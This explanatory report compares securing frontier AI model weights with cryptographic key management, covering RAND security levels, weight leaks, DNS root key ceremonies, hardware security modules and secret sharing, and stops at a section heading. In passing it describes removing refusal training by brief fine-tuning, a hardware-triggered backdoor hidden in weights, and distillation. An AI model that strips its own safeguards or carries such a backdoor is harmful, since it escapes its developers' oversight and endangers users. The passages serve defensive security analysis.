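# Custody of frontier AI model weights: what cryptographic key management can teach

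## What is being guarded, and against whom?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a huge number of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The software that runs this arithmetic is fairly ordinary. Most of the differences between models are in their weights. For the most advanced models, which the industry calls frontier models, the weights fill terabytes (trillions of bytes) of storage.

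Like model weights, cryptographic keys are numbers, though very short ones. Banks use them to authorise payments, and websites use them to prove their identity. Anyone who copies a key or a set of weights can use it just as its owner can. Banks and internet companies have spent decades working out how to create, store and use keys without leaking them. This practice is called key management, and it is a natural place to look for ideas about guarding weights.

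### Why a copy is enough

A stolen model costs little to run compared with what it cost to develop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are now old, but the figures illustrate how much a thief saves by paying only to run a model, and not for the research, data and months of computing that went into it.

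Besides the weights, a thief needs chips to run them on and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. Keeping the architecture secret adds little protection, because an engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

Models with published weights show how little else someone needs to run a model. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its own systems, it did the forensic work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the attacker's data left the company's environment. The model's developer took no part in the work and could not see it. Someone running a stolen closed model would have the same privacy.

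Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many such safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief who copies the weights gets the safeguards too. But the thief can then fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on new examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the same numbers that produce the refusals, and it can suppress the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge largely in place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that this takes a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes. The survey of attacks in *TamperBench* (2026) similarly reports that a few harmful examples can be enough. Even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, and some attacks delete the internal pattern associated with refusing, without any training.

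*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this to argue against restricting weights. In a 2024 experiment that it cites, fine-tuning a model on ten examples through OpenAI's own paid service compromised its safety training for less than 20 cents, so keeping the weights secret had not prevented the attack. That is a fair point about fine-tuning services, but a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples, monitor the altered model and close the account. It can also add filters that are separate from the weights, and a thief would run the weights without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, compares stolen closed weights to open ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

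### Theft, misuse and tampering

Custody means the people, rules and equipment that decide where a secret exists, who may use it and who may copy it. Controlling where weights exist is difficult because they are used in several places. RAND's researchers considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Offline copies are kept encrypted in backup and are not loaded on any AI chip. Serving copies are loaded on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to answer requests around the clock. Theft occurs when a copy ends up somewhere the custodians did not allow, whether an outsider broke in or an employee took it.

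Misuse through the ordinary interface is a different problem, because the attacker sends requests as any customer would, without taking the weights. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of doing this at scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND's study covers "mimicry" as well as copying, so its 38 routes of attack include distillation, even though securing the weights does not prevent it.

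Criminals also steal access through "LLMjacking", in which they take a company's login credentials and resell the use of its AI account. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The victim can cancel a stolen credential, which isn't possible with a stolen copy of the weights.

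Tampering changes the contents of the file but leaves it in the owner's possession. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an example that the security firm CertiK demonstrated. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the attack uses those differences to make a model issue commands to other software only when it runs on particular hardware. A tester using other chips could easily miss it. Good custody makes tampering harder because an attacker must reach the file to alter it, but detecting a change requires a separate tool, the digital signature.

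### The cryptography involved

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. A typical modern key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so there are 2^256 possible keys, far too many to try. The method is fast and suits very large files. Its weakness is that both ends need the same key, so someone has to deliver it without anyone else seeing it.

Public-key encryption solves the delivery problem with a pair of linked keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the result. Public-key encryption is slow, so in practice people use it to send a symmetric key, then encrypt most of the data with that key.

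The owner of a key pair can also use it to sign a file. The owner combines the file with the private key to produce a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key signed this exact file, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. A developer could sign its weights at the end of training and have every machine check the signature before loading them. This would expose later tampering, but not a backdoor already present at signing.

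All of this assumes that people know whose public key they have. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's address. Certificate authorities are organisations that check these claims and sign them, and web browsers come with a list of the authorities they accept. Anyone who copied an authority's private key could issue convincing certificates for sites they do not own, so these keys are among the most closely guarded anywhere.

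The technique that matters most for weights is envelope encryption, which protects a big secret with a small one. It takes three steps:

1. The owner's software generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A second key, the key-encryption key, encrypts the data key. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable version. The key-encryption key stays somewhere much better guarded, often inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is built not to give them out.
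3. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the system that guards the key-encryption key. That system checks whether the request meets its rules, decrypts the data key and releases it to the machine, which can now decrypt the weights.

One terabyte of encrypted weights can sit on ordinary disks, because the secret that needs real protection is now 32 bytes, some thirty billion times smaller. The owner can also replace the key-encryption key by re-encrypting only the data key, without touching the weights.

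The weakness is in the third step. Once the data key is released, the machine holds it and soon holds the readable weights too, because running a large model directly on encrypted numbers is far too slow to be practical. An offline copy may go years without a release, but a serving copy needs one before it can answer anything, and its weights then stay decrypted for as long as the service runs. Envelope encryption still protects the file on disk but does little for the copy in the chips' memory. RAND's benchmarks reflect that the copy in memory is harder to protect. They call for keys in a proper key management system at the second of five levels, and for hardware that shields weights during use only at the fourth.

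### RAND's attackers and levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, RAND researchers sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A system at the matching security level, SL1 to SL5, should withstand attacks in that category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scheme to research know-how.

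| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled employee |
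| SL4 | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | One of the few operations a leading state ranks highest |

The third row groups criminal gangs with unhappy researchers, who have little in common, because RAND judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. This grouping also means that a developer at SL2 has no adequate defense against its own staff, which RAND names as one of the biggest risks at that level. The fourth row covers fairly routine operations. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred of them a year, so a state could try one on an AI developer without giving up many others.

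The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The definitions also become more tentative at higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with what existed at the time. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

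A custodian of weights can at least list the copies and draw a boundary around them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation.

The scale dates from 2024, and AI has changed the attackers since. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns in an essay for the US think tank IFP that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If so, the budgets in the table are less reliable than they were. An operation that took ten professionals in 2024 may take fewer now, and a developer that built its defences for a lone hacker may face attacks closer to the third category.

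### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Its sources point to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with selected researchers and Mistral with early customers, so the leaks appear to have come from people who held copies legitimately, not from break-ins at the developers. The report's finding and RAND's count can therefore both be correct.

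No theft from a frontier developer appears to have been publicly confirmed between then and early December 2026. The closest case was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. A month later, Fireworks said that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 describes the models as incomplete weights. "Incomplete" is ambiguous, because a partly trained model would still run, but a file with missing pieces might not.

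Greig reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, which puts the attack in RAND's third category at most. In a second intrusion, on October 24, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. So weights held by a supplier were within criminals' reach in 2026, and the supplier took about a month to tell the public.

That delay is a reason for caution about the clean record at frontier developers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that kind go undetected for years. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

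Key custodians face the same patient attackers as developers of frontier models, and have been defending against them for much longer. Much of their success depends on keeping the secret tiny and taking it out of storage as rarely as possible. Developers can do neither, because a frontier model's weights are a very large file in use all day. Which of the custodians' habits still help under those conditions?

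## How are the most sensitive cryptographic keys guarded?

The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Its original design had no way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker who tampered with answers could send people to the wrong machine. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The operator of each level of the directory signs the keys of the level below, in a chain that starts from a single root key at the top. Anyone who copied the private half of the root key could forge the start of the chain.

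ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the root key through IANA, its arm for managing the root. The key is worth studying because IANA is so open about it. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists eighteen public documents on the subject, including the password rules and the plan for replacing the key in an emergency.

*Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), written by a Verisign engineer, explains how Verisign and ICANN divide the work of signing the DNS root. Verisign, which maintains the root's records, signs them with its own working key, which it replaces every three months. ICANN's root key signs only the short list of keys currently in use, so ICANN needs to take it out just four times a year.

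### Two sites, two safes and a table of roles

IANA keeps the root key at two duplicate sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and normally alternates between them. At each site, the safes are in a cage inside a ceremony room. Armed guards and remote staff monitor the sensors around the clock, according to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023). Nobody may be alone in the room or the cage.

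The first safe holds the equipment: the HSMs that contain the key, a laptop, a DVD with the laptop's operating system, and encrypted backups of the key. The second holds safe deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the HSMs. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that each box has two locks. IANA has the key to one, and an outsider has the key to the other.

The roles below come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

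| Role | What the person holds | Minimum at a signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator (staff) | IANA's key to the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness (staff) | Nothing, but the administrator cannot enter the inner rooms without one | 2 |
| Controller of the equipment safe | Its combination | 1 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | Its combination | 1 |
| System administrator (staff) | Codes for programming the door and alarm systems | 1 |
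| Crypto officer (outsider) | The second key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery key share holder (outsider) | One share of the key that decrypts the backups | None, but 5 of 7 for a recovery |

That makes nine people, though ICANN counts at least a dozen, including people elsewhere who grant access to the building. Each site has its own seven crypto officers and the two sites share the seven recovery holders, making 21 outsiders in all. They come from the internet's technical community, have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign, and are not contractually required to attend.

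IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) confirms the current quorums of three of seven to activate an HSM and five of seven to recover the backup key. It also gives the PIN for every smartcard as 11223344. The PIN evidently isn't meant to keep anyone out, so security depends on who has the cards and who is watching.

ICANN's staff could perhaps, in principle, use the root key without the outsiders. Between them they have the combinations, the door codes and one key to every box, and a locksmith can force the other lock. But they would have to do it on camera, and the crypto officers would find broken locks and torn bags at the next ceremony. Misuse is still possible, but the outsiders make it difficult to hide. This fits the policy's stated aim, which singles out "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" as completely unacceptable. ICANN argues that the root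 key is worth something only while people have good reason to believe that nobody has copied it.

### An afternoon in Culpeper

The latest ceremony, the 63rd, began on November 12, 2026. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), its purpose was to sign the keys that Verisign will use in the first quarter of 2027. IANA allowed four and a half hours and kept the next day in reserve.

Preparation for a ceremony starts a month or two earlier, when Verisign sends IANA a request file with the public keys it wants signed. The file divides the coming quarter into nine slots of about ten days. IANA staff write a script that lists every action in order.

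On the day, the two controllers open their safes and the participants carry the equipment into the ceremony room. Every item is in a sealed, numbered, tamper-evident bag, and witnesses check the numbers against the records of the previous ceremony. The crypto officers and the administrator unlock the boxes together. The administrator starts the laptop from the DVD, which nobody can overwrite, and connects it to an HSM by cable. Three smartcards go into the HSM one at a time. At least three crypto officers must then stay in the room while the HSM is active.

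Next the participants check that they are about to sign the right request file. The laptop computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and displays it as a list of English words. One list from 2022 begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while everyone else compares them with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

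The private key stays behind when the new signatures leave on a USB drive. IANA usually sends the signatures to Verisign the next day. Before the participants can leave, staff seal the cards and equipment in new bags and return them to the safes.

For the November ceremony, IANA published the script with the witnesses' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop's operating system, and the logs from both the laptop and the HSM. Judging by the times in the log names, all four signing runs started within fifteen minutes of each other. Participants spent the rest of the afternoon getting the key out, putting it away, and creating evidence that nobody had done anything else with it.

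External auditors also attend the ceremonies. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions for the root key, covering the period to November 30, 2025. A clean audit shows that staff followed the controls, but an auditor cannot learn from watching a ceremony go to plan whether those controls would stop a very capable state.

### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, workers in El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing them. They replaced the first lock without trouble, but the old lock on the second safe failed and they couldn't open the safe.

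IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the fault the next day. The key was in no danger, and IANA could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, but the people were harder to arrange. In APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), one of the crypto officers recalls that three of them could stay a few extra days, the minimum number needed. A locksmith then drilled out the lock, as the manufacturer recommends. The drilling took 20 hours, with IANA staff guarding the room in shifts, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). The ceremony took place on the evening of February 15, three days late, the first delay in ten years. Internet users noticed nothing because IANA signs a quarter ahead.

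Two months later the pandemic closed borders, and the officers could not travel to the ceremony. Domain Incite, a news site for the domain industry, reported at the time that DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July without one. Four officers therefore mailed their deposit-box keys to California in tamper-evident bags. Kühne wrote on the site RIPE Labs that IANA staff stood in for them while they took part remotely, and that the group signed nine months of keys instead of three.

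This kept the internet's directory working, but during that ceremony ICANN's staff physically held everything they needed to use the key, and the outsiders only watched. A quorum of people who live far apart is hard to corrupt but also hard to assemble, and IANA had to give up some protection against corruption to get around the difficulty of assembling one.

There is no such workaround if a single government keeps foreign officers out of both sites. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a serving crypto officer points out that this could happen because both sites are in the United States, and suggests that ICANN consider further sites near its offices in Geneva or Singapore.

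### Replacing the root key

IANA has replaced the root key only twice. The first replacement came in October 2018, a year later than planned. The second took effect on October 11, 2026, when the new key began signing the root. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports no sign of widespread disruption.

A new key can be made quickly, but replacing the old one is slow because each server that checks DNSSEC signatures has its own copy of the public root key. A server without the new key would reject genuine answers after the switch. IANA therefore published the new public key on January 11, 2025, 21 months before the switch, according to a timeline presented at DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers. It plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

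IANA also prepared to reverse the key replacement. The logs in its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) show four sets of signatures from the August ceremony for the coming quarter. One continued the replacement, another extended the existing phase, and two were for backing out. If many servers had failed in October, the operators would already have had the signatures to back out, without assembling a quorum in a crisis.

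### Inside a hardware security module

Participants in a root ceremony never see the private key, and it is never loaded onto the laptop. IANA had an HSM generate the key using randomness from inside the device, so there was no earlier copy on an ordinary computer that had to be deleted. Outside software refers to the key only by a label. It sends the HSM the label and the data to be signed, and the HSM returns a signature.

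The set of commands has to be small, since each one is a possible way to extract the key. One well-known attack uses two commands that look harmless. The attacker first uses a badly configured HSM to export key A encrypted under key B, which is a normal way to make a backup. The attacker then submits the encrypted key as if it were an ordinary message for the HSM to decrypt with key B, and the HSM returns key A in readable form. Giving each key a fixed purpose prevents this, because a key for making backups can then never decrypt messages.

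To protect against physical attacks, a typical HSM keeps a master key in a small memory and encrypts everything else in the device under it. If sensors detect drilling, an opened cover or abnormal temperature or voltage, the circuit erases the master key, which is only a few bytes long, and the rest becomes unreadable. According to ICANN's explainer, even dropping or shaking one of the root's HSMs will destroy its contents.

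Because an HSM destroys its keys so readily, the keys need backups. When IANA creates a root key, the HSM exports it only after encrypting it under another key, and IANA makes two such encrypted copies for each site. This is envelope encryption again, and the recovery holders have the shares of the key that encrypts the root key.

If anyone loses track of a backup in transit, even briefly, IANA must treat the new key as compromised and never put it into service. This rule is practical because IANA can generate a replacement key at another ceremony. No company would discard a frontier model because someone briefly lost track of a copy.

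Buyers compare HSMs by FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels.

| Level | Main physical requirement | Who can operate the device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No login requirement |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Anyone who logs in to an authorised role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover | Individually identified users |
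| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure, plus active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Individually identified users with more than one form of proof |

For the root key, IANA accepts an HSM certified at level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, or at level 3 of the new one. A device still under review for the new certificate also qualifies. The root key may therefore now sit in a device below the highest level. This is less of a concern because an attacker would first have to get a drill past the guards and the cage. Level 4 might matter more for an HSM in a rented data centre.

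### Using a key without stealing it

None of these levels helps much against an intruder who gives the device valid instructions. An attacker who takes over a server that is allowed to send requests to an HSM cannot extract the key, but can have the HSM sign forged documents. The HSM can check that a request comes from an authorised server and follows the HSM's rules, but it cannot detect that an attacker controls the server. Intruders have obtained fraudulent certificates from certificate authorities in this way.

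The HSM still limits the damage. Its owner can cut off the intruder's access and, with good logs, work out what the intruder signed, whereas someone with a copy of the key can keep signing in private indefinitely. But any forgeries the intruder has already made remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

Most of the root ceremony defends against this kind of misuse. The HSM has no network connection and is switched off nearly all the time. The policy allows the root key to sign only the root's list of keys, apart from a signature that proves possession of the key itself. Each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and normally may not expire more than 180 days in the future, which limits the damage a bad one could do.

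Reading the words has a weakness, because the laptop that displays them also passes the data to the HSM. Malicious software could show the right words and submit the wrong file. This is presumably why the operating system comes on a disc that nobody can alter, and why IANA publishes the full image with its hash. Outsiders can inspect the software before the next ceremony.

### How to split a secret

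Three crypto officers must present cards to activate an HSM, but the device already contains the entire key, so someone who defeated the hardware could bypass the quorum. The recovery quorum offers stronger protection because the key that decrypts the backups is mathematically split among the recovery holders, and fewer than five shares reveal nothing about the key.

The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but any number of lines pass through one point. For a 2-of-3 quorum, the dealer (the person or device that creates the shares) encodes the secret as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the line.

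The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing every result by 17 and keeping the remainder. Counting goes up to 16 and starts again at 0. Let the secret be 5. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, here 3, and gets

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. Any two holders can find it:

- **Holders 1 and 2** see the line rise from 8 to 11 in one step, so the slope is 3. One step back from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5.
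- **Holders 2 and 3** see it rise from 11 to 14, again a slope of 3. Two steps back from 11 gives 11 − 6 = 5.
- **Holders 1 and 3** see it rise by 6 in two steps. Half of 6 is 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.

Modulo 17, you can halve any number, even an odd one, by multiplying it by 9. This undoes a doubling because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. In the third case, 6 × 9 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 3.

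Holder 1, who has only the share 8, knows the method and the modulus, and so knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17. If the secret were 5, the slope would be 3. If it were 12, the slope would be 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any of the 17 slopes. The chance of receiving the share 8 is therefore 1 in 17 whatever the secret is, so the share gives holder 1 no reason to favour one secret over another.

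The same goes for the other two holders. Even unlimited computing power would not help them, because a single share contains no information about the key. Ordinary encryption, by contrast, is safe because breaking it would take too long.

The modulus is essential because, with ordinary whole numbers, holder 2 would know that 11 equals the secret plus twice the slope, and could conclude that the secret is odd. Modulo 17, holder 2 can't conclude this, because an even secret plus an even number can wrap round to an odd result. The dealer must also allow a slope of 0, even though it makes every share equal to the secret, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 8 as the secret.

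For larger quorums the line becomes a curve. A k-of-n scheme uses

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the secret, the coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ are random, and p is a prime number larger than both s and n. Any k points determine the curve, and k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. A 5-of-7 scheme needs four random coefficients. It survives the loss of two shares and resists four dishonest holders. Raising k makes collusion harder and recovery more fragile, a trade that also faces anyone choosing a quorum for the key to a set of weights.

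The basic method does not detect false shares. Suppose holder 2 reports 12 instead of 11. Holders 1 and 2 then calculate a slope of 4 and a secret of 4. Holder 2, who knows the report was 1 too high, can privately add 1 to the answer to get the real secret. More elaborate versions let holders check one another's shares.

A bigger weakness is that somebody has to bring the shares together. The complete secret then exists briefly on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it and use it without the quorum. IANA addresses this by reassembling the secret inside an HSM, but security then depends on trusting the hardware again.

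### Signing without putting the key back together

With threshold signing, the key never exists in one place during signing. Each holder uses a share to make part of a signature, and anyone can combine enough parts into a complete one. The holders can also use a related procedure to create the key jointly, so no dealer ever knows it.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that signing a message means multiplying its hash by the secret key, and that the hash is 4. The full signature is 5 × 4 = 20, or 3 modulo 17. Holder 1 computes 8 × 4 = 32, or 15 modulo 17. Holder 2 computes 11 × 4 = 44, or 10 modulo 17. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second recovers the secret, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Doing the same to the partial signatures gives 2 × 15 − 10 = 20, or 3 modulo 17, which is the correct signature. Neither holder has revealed a share to the other.

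The example is insecure as it stands, because anyone could divide the signature by the hash to get the key. Real schemes replace the hash with a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying the point by a number is easy, but as far as anyone knows, ordinary computers cannot feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. One widely used type of signature, BLS, works almost exactly like the example. Other types need several rounds of messages between the holders.

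Threshold signing would suit custodians who cannot meet. After the problems of 2020, The Register listed distributing the people and equipment as one of IANA's options, though the crypto officers were still gathering around a hardware security module in November 2026. But in a distributed ceremony, each holder would need a secure machine instead of a metal key, and the public would have to watch several rooms. It also would not stop misuse through the normal approval process, because holders who are tricked into approving a bad request will still produce a valid signature.

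The method also relies on signing being simple. In the example, the key enters the calculation through a single multiplication, so the results from the shares add up to the result for the whole key. A language model passes its data through many layers of multiplications, with steps in between that do not add up in this way. Custodians could easily split the 32-byte key that encrypts an offline copy of the weights. But splitting the weights themselves, so that several parties could run the model while none of them could read it, would take too much extra computation and communication to be practical for a frontier model in daily service.

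## How do weights differ from keys in size and frequency of use?

IANA takes the internet's root key out of its safe four times a year. Most keys are used far more often, and how often a key is used largely determines how its owner can protect it.

### From root keys to server keys

Website certificates cover the whole range. Let's Encrypt, run by the non-profit ISRG, is the largest certificate authority by number of certificates. Browsers trust its root keys directly. The existing two were ten and five years old when *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony* (Gable, 2025) set out the plans for two new ones. ISRG created the new keys in September 2025, in a ceremony held to "formally witness and document" the event (ISRG, 2025). One of the new roots is valid until 2045.

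A root key is used for little except signing certificates for a few intermediate keys. Let's Encrypt's *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy* lists six from the 2025 ceremony. Intermediate keys sign the certificates that websites use. Let's Encrypt's signed about ten million a day in late 2025, an average of 116 a second, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026). Each website also has its own key, which its server uses whenever a browser opens a new connection, to prove that the browser has reached the right site.

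A ceremony is practical for a root key because people need to meet only once every few years. Software has to check each request to an intermediate key, because people can't meet 116 times a second. Many website owners keep the server key in an ordinary file, without an HSM, and protect it mainly by replacing it often. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Changes to Let's Encrypt Certificates* announces shorter certificate lifetimes, which reduce the time a stolen server key stays useful and leave owners little choice but to automate renewal.

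Large cloud companies run entire hierarchies of keys this way. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes data keys at the bottom, key-encryption keys above them, and three layers of master keys on top. Each server in the system fetches a master key when it starts and a fresh copy every day. The system re-encrypts all customers' keys every month. No one attends these operations. People check the programs beforehand rather than each use of a key, and Google's policy is to run only code that it has built, tested and reviewed in a way it can verify.

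In hierarchies like these, the keys used most often do the least damage if stolen. A thief with a website's key can impersonate that website until the certificate expires or the owner revokes it, while a thief with a root key can impersonate any website. Owners can therefore accept more exposure for the keys they use most often.

The copy of the weights used to serve customers contains the same numbers as the copy in secure storage, so the most exposed copy is worth as much to a thief as the best-guarded one. This is a bigger obstacle to applying key management practices to weights than the number of uses alone. Banks and certificate authorities also use some secrets constantly, but they design their systems so that those secrets are not their most valuable ones.

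### Where each copy falls on the scale

A developer has several kinds of copy, and they differ in use almost as much as keys do.

| Copy | When something reads the weights | Most similar key | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving copies | For every token, all day | A website's server key | Automated rules |
| Research copies | Many times a day, by different people running different code | An intermediate key with many operators | Approval for access, then automated limits on what can leave |
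| Training checkpoints | After a crash, or to test progress | An intermediate key | Automated encryption and access rules |
| Backups | After a loss, or to test recovery | The encrypted backup of a root key | A ceremony |
| Retired models | Perhaps never | An old root key kept in a safe | A ceremony, or deletion |

Training checkpoints are snapshots of the model that the training software saves so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Many accumulate during training, and by the end the latest ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Machines fail at all hours during a large training run. If each restart required a ceremony, thousands of expensive chips would sit idle while the custodians travelled to it, so software has to be able to load a checkpoint without the custodians.

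Research copies are probably the hardest to handle. Customers need only the model's answers, but some researchers study the weights directly or change them, and they keep writing new code to do it. Google's method of reviewing a program once and then trusting it works much better for a serving system that runs the same software for weeks than for a researcher who runs a new experiment every day.

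Backups and retired models could sit under seal for months, so a ceremony for them is realistic. A copy's place in the table can also change. If customers ask for an old model back, the developer has to load it onto accelerators, and the guards around the safe don't protect the copy in use.

### Why encryption stops at the chip

Envelope encryption protects a copy only on disk and in transit, whichever row of the table it belongs to. A machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, because ordinary encryption doesn't preserve the relationships between numbers that arithmetic depends on. For example, if the model has to multiply a weight of 3 by 2, encryption might turn the 3 into 4,017. Doubling that gives 8,034, which decrypts to something unrelated to 6. Good encryption is designed to destroy such relationships because they would help an attacker. The chip therefore has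 to use the actual 3, and use it again for the next token.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, can keep the readable values in a smaller space, but they are still readable inside it. In the tests in *EnclaveX* (2026), the slowdown was about 11 to 38%. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for RAND's highest security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation" and ask for tamper protection around the parts of the chip where this happens.

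Fully homomorphic encryption, unlike ordinary encryption, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, and the owner of the key can decrypt the result to get the right answer. In the version that researchers mostly use for language models, each multiplication reduces how many more an encrypted number can go through, and a slow operation called bootstrapping restores that capacity. Language models need a lot of bootstrapping because they have many layers, one feeding into the next.

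Running a language model on encrypted data is still extremely slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model with eight billion parameters, took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 accelerator and 25.3 seconds on eight. That is a prompt of roughly a hundred words, and the times don't include generating a reply. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) also measures text generation under encryption, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on an H100, and each new token then took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before the paper's improvements. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than three days. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times larger than GPT-2 small.

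Even these figures understate the computation needed to hide weights, because both projects were designed to hide the customer's prompt from the company running the model. The project by You and colleagues leaves the weights readable, so applying them mostly means multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation, as *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains. Encrypting only the weights and leaving the prompt readable would save little computation, because the first layer's results would be encrypted and the second layer would have to multiply them by more encrypted weights.

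If encrypted models ever ran fast enough, protecting weights would become a key-management problem. A developer could run the encrypted model on anyone's machines and guard only the small key that decrypts the answers. That key would be in constant use, like a server key, but it would fit in an HSM. For now, encryption slows computation too much to do this with any frontier model.

### A terabyte against 32 bytes

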